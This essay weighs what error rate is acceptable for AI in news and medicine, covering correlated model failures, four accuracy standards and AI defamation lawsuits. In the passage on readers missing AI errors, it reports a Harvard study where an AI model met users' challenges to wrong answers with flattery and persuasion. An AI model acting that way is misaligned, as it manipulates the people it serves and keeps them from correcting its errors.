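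Which models a reader combines probably matters too. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated how similarly 38 models write by measuring how much a compression program could save by compressing their texts together. Agreement on wrong answers beyond what chance would predict was about half as large for the least similar pairs as for the most similar. They allowed for some wrong options being more tempting than others, but their formula for chance agreement uses each model's overall error rate, so hard questions could still account for part of the excess.

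Two other studies found less overlap between some leading models. In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, the correlation between Claude's and Gemini's scores was 0.12, while weaker models' scores had an average correlation of 0.90. Those scores measure average "fidelity deviation" on each question, which isn't a count of factual errors. *HalluScore* (2026) found that GPT-5's false answers usually overlapped by less than 35% with those of any other model, though a model that makes few errors has fewer to share.

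There is less evidence about news. heise online's *European Broadcasting Union* reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope after his death. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots drew on noticeably different sources for the same events, so web search may make such shared errors rarer. But the chatbots' shared reliance on English Wikipedia for questions in Hindi could lead them to the same wrong answers. Researchers could use the team's public data to count how often two chatbots chose the same wrong option about the same story.

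### Newspapers repeat each other too

The 1,000 independent writers are also unrealistic because newspapers buy many of their stories from the same few news agencies and, as Baerns found in Germany, pass on the agencies' errors unchecked. Porlezza and colleagues are right that errors are "multiplied" in this way, but their claim that the errors grow "exponentially" is probably an exaggeration. If 40 papers print a faulty report, there are 40 copies of the error, and the number grows further only if others copy from those papers.

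Suppose 600 of the 1,000 writers copy one agency report and the other 400 do their own reporting, with a 5% chance of error for the agency and for each independent writer. The average is still 50 false answers, but there is now a 5% chance that most readers are misled, the same as with the AI model. The chance that a misled reader's friend got the right answer falls from 95% to about 61%. It stays well above zero only because 400 writers didn't copy.

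The source surveys can't show how common this is because they left out agency copy and didn't check whether other papers had made the same mistake. They covered the part of the newspaper where errors are most likely to be independent. If many reporters use the same AI models, their own errors may also become more alike. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers in which about 9% of new articles were at least partly AI-generated.

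Few studies directly compare shared errors among people with those among AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But the human range comes from a 2014 publication, so those people can't have answered the same questions. This matters because forecasters also make similar errors when an event surprises everyone, and some sets of questions contain more surprises than others.

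The joint test of journalists and an assistant could measure this properly with a small addition. For 100 of the questions, the organisers could collect answers from ten journalists and from ten separate chats with the assistant, then report how often two journalists gave the same wrong answer and how often two chats did. Since both sides would answer the same questions, a harder test alone couldn't explain a higher figure for the assistant. Adding a second assistant would show whether asking another chatbot is a useful check. The journalists would have to work separately but be free to read agency reports, because otherwise the test would exclude the copying it is meant to measure.

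### What people would have read instead

An AI system that answers more questions gives more right answers as well as more wrong ones. If 91% of Google's Overviews are right, there are about ten correct answers for every wrong one, so "tens of millions" of wrong answers an hour also means hundreds of millions of right ones. We can't tell from the number of wrong answers alone whether people are better informed.

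For that we need the error rate of whatever people would have read otherwise. If n answers replace other reading, the change in the number of false answers is

n × (AI error rate − error rate of the alternative).

Suppose Google shows 2.5 trillion Overviews a year and 9% are wrong, for a total of 225 billion false answers. Whether that means more or fewer errors overall depends on what people would otherwise have read. If those pages gave a wrong answer 12% of the time, the Overviews prevent 75 billion false answers a year. If the pages were wrong only 6% of the time, the Overviews add 75 billion.

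The alternative to an AI answer is often social media or television rather than a newspaper. *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (The Online Citizen, 2026) reports that in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 54% of people got news from social media and video networks, 52% from television and 51% from news organisations' websites and apps. The newspaper surveys provide no error rate for social media posts.

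Many people also use chatbots in addition to other news. The most common use, reported by 42% of those who get news from chatbots, was asking a follow-up question. CJR describes interviews with 53 other people, who likewise saw chatbots as a supplement to reporting. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a story she has just read might otherwise have asked nobody. In that case the chatbot's answer, right or wrong, adds to the information she would have received anyway.

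An overall improvement can also leave some readers worse off. In an invented example, a chatbot is wrong 9% of the time. Without it, half of its users would have used a search engine and been misled 8% of the time, 30% would have relied on social media and been misled 20% of the time, and the remaining 20% would have read a newspaper and been misled 3% of the time. Their combined error rate would have been 10.6%, so switching to the chatbot reduces false answers by about 15%. But the former newspaper readers now get three times as many false answers, and the former search users get slightly more. If the chatbot gives everyone the same answers, its users are also more likely to be wrong about the same things.

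## Whether matching human accuracy is the right standard

People who agree about the error rates can still disagree about whether matching human accuracy is good enough. Some think AI should have to do better than people. Others would set a fixed limit on errors regardless of how people perform, and still others would look only at whether readers end up better informed.

### The case for parity

If a newsroom's writers and an AI assistant each make five errors per 100 statements, and the errors are equally serious, switching to the assistant leaves readers no worse informed on average. If the assistant is also faster, a newsroom that refuses it makes its readers wait longer for news that is no more accurate.

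This argument is most persuasive where skilled people are scarce. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, describe a Copenhagen hospital that introduced an AI system to diagnose osteoarthritis from knee X-rays. They answer their title's question "Not necessarily", provided that AI keeps to reasonable standards and helps understaffed departments. They also ask whether a slightly less accurate machine would be worth having if it reduced the workload, which would be a looser standard than matching human accuracy.

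According to Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025), Dario Amodei suspected that AI models probably hallucinate less than humans, but "in more surprising ways". He didn't say that matching the human error rate would be good enough, although AI executives' comparisons sometimes sound that way. If AI errors are more surprising, that is a reason to think parity might not be enough.

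The main objection to parity is that equal error rates don't guarantee equal harm. An assistant's errors could do more harm than a newspaper's if they were more serious, if nobody corrected them, or if every user received the same one. A defender of parity can reasonably reply that the assistant and the newspaper should match on those things too, but the standard then loses the simplicity that made it attractive.

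Another objection is that the human record is poor. Porlezza and Russ-Mohl call the error rates in American newspapers "an alarming trend". The evidence for a trend is weak, but an error rate near 50% would be alarming even if it had never changed. An AI system that matched it would get a fact wrong in about half its stories.

A parity standard can also become easier to meet without anyone deciding to lower it. Suppose a newsroom's writers make five errors per 100 statements and its AI assistant makes six, so the assistant fails. The newsroom then lays off its copy editors, and the writers' rate rises to seven. The assistant now passes without having improved. Freezing the baseline at an agreed date would prevent this, but it wouldn't fix a baseline that was poor to begin with.

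Still, rejecting an AI system that is as inaccurate as newspapers doesn't help readers, because the newspapers they are left with are no better. The poor human record is a better argument for raising the standard for both humans and AI than for rejecting AI.

### Asking more of AI than of people

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) argues that AI systems should meet stricter standards of truthfulness than people do, partly because AI systems are harder to hold accountable. Penalties for lying often depend on intent to deceive, and intent is a hard concept to apply to software. An employee who lies for a company may be personally liable, but nobody can punish an AI system in the same way.

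They also expect high standards to be less of a burden for AI than for people. AI could plausibly meet standards that people can't, and automated checks could make it cheaper to monitor. Restricting what software may say also seems less objectionable than restricting what people may say.

*Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that AI systems of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. This standard compares an AI system with other AI systems rather than with people, so it can rise as AI improves. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) argue that developers should have to reduce even small, plausible inaccuracies, because these add up to a long-term harm to science, education and public knowledge.

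News readers may miss AI errors more often than human ones, which is the most practical reason to hold AI to a higher standard than human accuracy in news. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements", and plausible errors are hard to spot. Challenging the chatbot may not help. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which consultants pushed back on answers they believed were wrong, and the AI model responded with flattery and other persuasion techniques.

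We can work out how much better AI would need to be. Let h be the human error rate and u the share of human errors that readers notice, and let a and v be the same figures for AI. The AI leaves readers with no more unnoticed errors than people do if

a ≤ h × (1 − u) / (1 − v).

If readers notice 40% of human errors but only 20% of AI errors, the AI's error rate can be at most three-quarters of the human rate if it is to leave no more unnoticed errors than people do. If readers notice both equally often, the AI only needs to match the human rate. Requiring AI to be ten times as accurate as people therefore needs a justification other than this difference in detection.

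Nobody seems to have measured u and v for news, but surveys suggest that v may be low. BBC and Ipsos' *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (2025) reports that 64% of UK adults instinctively agreed that people should look out for mistakes in AI content, but only 38% had the instinct to question an AI summary. (Ipsos judged instinct by how quickly people answered.) But people may be just as uncritical of newspapers, in which case these results wouldn't justify a stricter standard for AI.

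The best objection to a stricter standard is that it can expose people to more errors. If people are wrong 10% of the time and an AI system 7%, a rule that AI must stay below 5% keeps the less accurate option in use. Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could capture the body that decides which AI statements are false and use it for censorship or propaganda. They would therefore aim the rules at egregious falsehoods and leave AI systems free to propose unconventional views.

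### What people say they would accept

When the Copenhagen hospital started using its AI system, the system misclassified the first patient. Lenskjold and colleagues then asked staff at a morning conference what error rates they would accept from people and from AI in diagnosing knee osteoarthritis from X-rays. On average, the staff would accept errors in 11.3% of cases from people but only 6.8% from AI.

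This is one of the few direct measurements of a double standard, but the averages come from only 44 employees, including secretaries, who all answered the question about people first. The averages exclude a 45th employee, who would have accepted error rates of 30% from people and 80% from AI. Including that person would raise the averages to about 11.7% for people and 8.4% for AI, shrinking the gap from 4.5 points to 3.3. Answers also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about nine points for each question.

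One man in the BBC and Ipsos focus groups explained such a double standard by saying that people know other people slip up but assume AI will be right "no matter what". In the accompanying survey of 2,000 UK adults, 84% said that a factual error would greatly affect their trust in an AI summary, and 81% said the same of an opinion presented as fact. These figures would be more informative alongside answers to the same questions about journalists' summaries, since errors there might bother people just as much.

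Just over a third of UK adults, and half of those under 35, told Ipsos that they trust AI to summarise information accurately. YouGov's *Do the British public trust search engine AI summaries?* found that 42% considered such summaries trustworthy and 35% didn't. Neither result shows that people trust AI too much, because that depends on how accurate the summaries are.

People's use of chatbots suggests a more relaxed standard than their stated views do. Nick Hagar interviewed twenty people who use AI to find news, and told CJR that they know the answers aren't perfect but find the convenience worth it for most purposes. Yet in a Reuters Institute report that CJR cites, only 12% of people on average were comfortable with journalism made entirely by AI. The two findings are compatible, since someone can be content to ask a chatbot about the World Cup and still want reporters to cover a war.

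A standard probably shouldn't stop readers from knowingly accepting a less accurate source to save time. But readers may not know how large the risk of error is. Some of Hagar's interviewees took a CNN citation as proof that the AI's answer was reliable, often without opening the link. Readers also can't accept the risk on behalf of people who are falsely accused in an AI's answer.

### Limits that ignore what people do

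For some errors, the acceptable number is close to zero whatever the human baseline. An editor who catches a reporter inventing a quotation doesn't first ask how often other reporters do it. Under the American Society of Professional Journalists' code, which Porlezza and Russ-Mohl quote, "Deliberate distortion is never permissible", but journalists are asked only to take care to avoid inadvertent errors.

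AI fabrications don't fit neatly into either half of that rule. In the BBC's first audit of AI assistants, 13% of the quotations the assistants attributed to BBC articles were altered or didn't appear in the article. This presumably wasn't deliberate distortion, but a politician quoted as saying something she never said has much the same complaint whether or not anyone intended it.

Testing cannot confirm that an assistant meets a limit of zero invented quotations. If it produces n quotations and all of them are genuine, we can be 95% confident only that its rate of invention is below about 3/n. Showing that it invents fewer than one quotation in 1,000 would take about 3,000 quotations, all genuine. An assistant could also meet a strict limit by never quoting anyone, which would leave readers with loose paraphrases instead.

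The more serious objection is that an error limit set without considering human accuracy can rule out an assistant that makes fewer errors than people do. If reporters garble 2% of quotations and an assistant garbles 0.5%, a limit of 0.1% would exclude the assistant, and readers would still get quotations with the reporters' higher error rate.

That objection is much weaker when the error is easy to prevent. Software can compare every quotation with its source and delete any that don't match word for word. An assistant with this check would rarely print an invented quotation from an article, so a broadcaster loses little by insisting on that standard. No such check exists for a quotation from an unrecorded interview, or for a death toll that officials keep revising. A near-zero limit on these errors would mean publishing very little, whether people or AI wrote the stories.

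### What readers end up believing

A fourth approach is to compare what people believe when they use the AI system with what they would believe without it. This accounts for readers who ignore wrong answers, who would otherwise have read something worse, or who would have read nothing. It also covers people and AI working together, which the other standards handle badly.

Radiology has better data on such arrangements than journalism does. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* cites a study by Tanno and colleagues in which AI-written reports averaged 0.29 clinically significant errors each, compared with 0.10 in the original reports. If the standard is matching human accuracy, a hospital should reject that AI system to write reports.

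But AI can do much better as a checker. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, the AI model Qwen3 identified 320 of 335 known errors in radiology reports, while three radiologists identified 223, 178 and 152. Every report in the test contained an error, so the test couldn't measure how often the model raises false alarms. Even so, a hospital that judged AI only by the reports it writes could miss a good use for it, and the same may be true of a newsroom.

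A comparison can also leave out people working without AI. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* reports that AI systems looking for bleeding inside the skull were right 90.1% of the time, while radiologists who could see the AI results were right 99.5% of the time. This is strong evidence against leaving the AI to work alone, but it doesn't show that the AI helped the radiologists, because the comparison doesn't include radiologists working without it.

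Net benefit seems the best of the four standards in principle and the hardest to apply. Evans and colleagues reject judging AI statements by their effects, at least to begin with, because somebody would have to trace those effects long after each statement. This would also miss people who never learn that they were deceived. People running a news test can measure errors in a few weeks, but finding out what readers believe a month later is a much bigger project.

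A total also lets gains for many people outweigh a serious harm to one. If a chatbot answers a million questions correctly and falsely tells someone that a named man is an embezzler, the overall balance may well be positive, but the man would still have a legitimate grievance.

### What negligence law looks at

In 2023, ChatGPT gave the journalist Frederick Riehl a made-up claim that the American radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled against him.

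A negligence claim depends on whether the defendant took the care a reasonable person in the same position would have taken, so the court in Walters's defamation suit against OpenAI didn't ask whether ChatGPT made more errors than people do. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, Walters offered no evidence of what procedures a reasonable publisher would have used, or that OpenAI had fallen short of them. He argued that releasing a system known to make things up was negligent in itself. The court replied that this would be strict liability, under which OpenAI would be liable for any false output however careful it had been.

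A developer with a high error rate is not necessarily negligent, and one with a low rate can still be negligent if it ignored an easy fix. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* reports that a US court found OpenAI had taken reasonable care because it had made "industry-leading" efforts to reduce hallucinations and had repeatedly warned users about them. Eric Goldman's blog points out that OpenAI is large enough to set the industry's standard itself, which makes industry practice a weaker test of reasonable care. Warnings can also protect a company without making its answers any more accurate.

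Evans and colleagues' idea of a negligent falsehood might have led to a different verdict, because it applies to the statement rather than to the developer's efforts. The lawsuit that Riehl asked about was filed after ChatGPT's data cutoff, and ChatGPT had already failed several times to summarise it. An AI system of the time could arguably have recognised that its next attempt was likely to be false.

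Walters also lost because Riehl didn't believe the accusation, and established within 90 minutes that it was false, and because Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages. The case is therefore a poor guide to what would happen to someone who suffered real harm. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects disclaimers to be less persuasive as people come to rely on AI. A lawsuit by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, may test this. The company says that customers cancelled contracts after Google's AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued it. It is seeking more than $100 million, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

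Two rulings in 2026 were less favourable to AI companies. A Munich court issued a temporary injunction against Google after its AI Overviews falsely linked two publishers to scams. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) explains that the court treated the Overviews as Google's own statements and rejected the argument that users could check them. Google, which plans to appeal, responded that the "overwhelming majority" of its Overviews are accurate. That may be true, but the publishers were complaining about particular false statements, not the overall error rate.

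In July, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation claim in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Starbuck alleges that Google's AI tools invented accusations against him, including sexual assault and a criminal record, after he had warned the company's legal department twice. The ruling means only that his claim could conceivably succeed, and the court has yet to decide the effect of Google's disclaimers. Because Starbuck is a public figure, he has to prove that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were, which is a higher standard than negligence. If he can prove that Google knew about the specific falsehoods and did nothing, a low overall error rate would be a poor defence.

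### One pair of error rates, four verdicts

In an earlier test, the Copenhagen hospital's AI system disagreed with experts about knee osteoarthritis in 13% of cases, and human readers did so in 10% to 14%. Experts sometimes disagree with each other too, so it is debatable whether some of these cases are errors. The staff survey gives possible limits for two of the standards.

| Standard | Test | Verdict on the AI's 13% |
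|---|---|---|
| Parity | No worse than the human readers | Passes against a reader at 14%, fails against one at 10% |
| AI should do better | At most 6.8%, the average that staff would accept from AI | Fails |
| Fixed limit | At most 11.3% for anyone, the average that staff would accept from people | Fails, as would a reader at 14% |
| Net benefit | Patients better off overall | Depends on how the hospital uses it |

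Whether the AI matches human accuracy depends on which reader it would replace. Its error rate is one percentage point higher than the 12% of a reader in the middle of the range. It would probably count as no worse than that reader under a five-point non-inferiority margin if the study were large enough, but not under strict parity.

The fixed limit is the most arbitrary of the four tests. Knee osteoarthritis isn't life-threatening, so a hospital could defend a limit of 15%, which the AI and all the readers would meet. For a disease that kills people when doctors miss it, even 5% might be too high.

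Suppose 1,000 patients have their knees X-rayed. A human reader with a 12% error rate would misdiagnose 120 of them, and the AI would misdiagnose 130. If nobody checked the diagnoses, the AI would be worth using only if the time it saved let radiologists prevent more than ten equally serious errors elsewhere, for example on more complicated scans. In Copenhagen, a specialist later read every X-ray. If such a specialist caught half the errors in either case, 65 would remain with the AI and 60 without it, so radiologists would have to use the saved time to prevent more than five errors elsewhere.

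That seems achievable, so the hospital had a reasonable case for continuing with the AI, despite what its staff said they would accept. The case depends on the specialist catching the AI's errors as well as she catches a colleague's. If she caught only 40% of the AI's errors, 78 would remain, and the saved time would have to prevent 18 errors.
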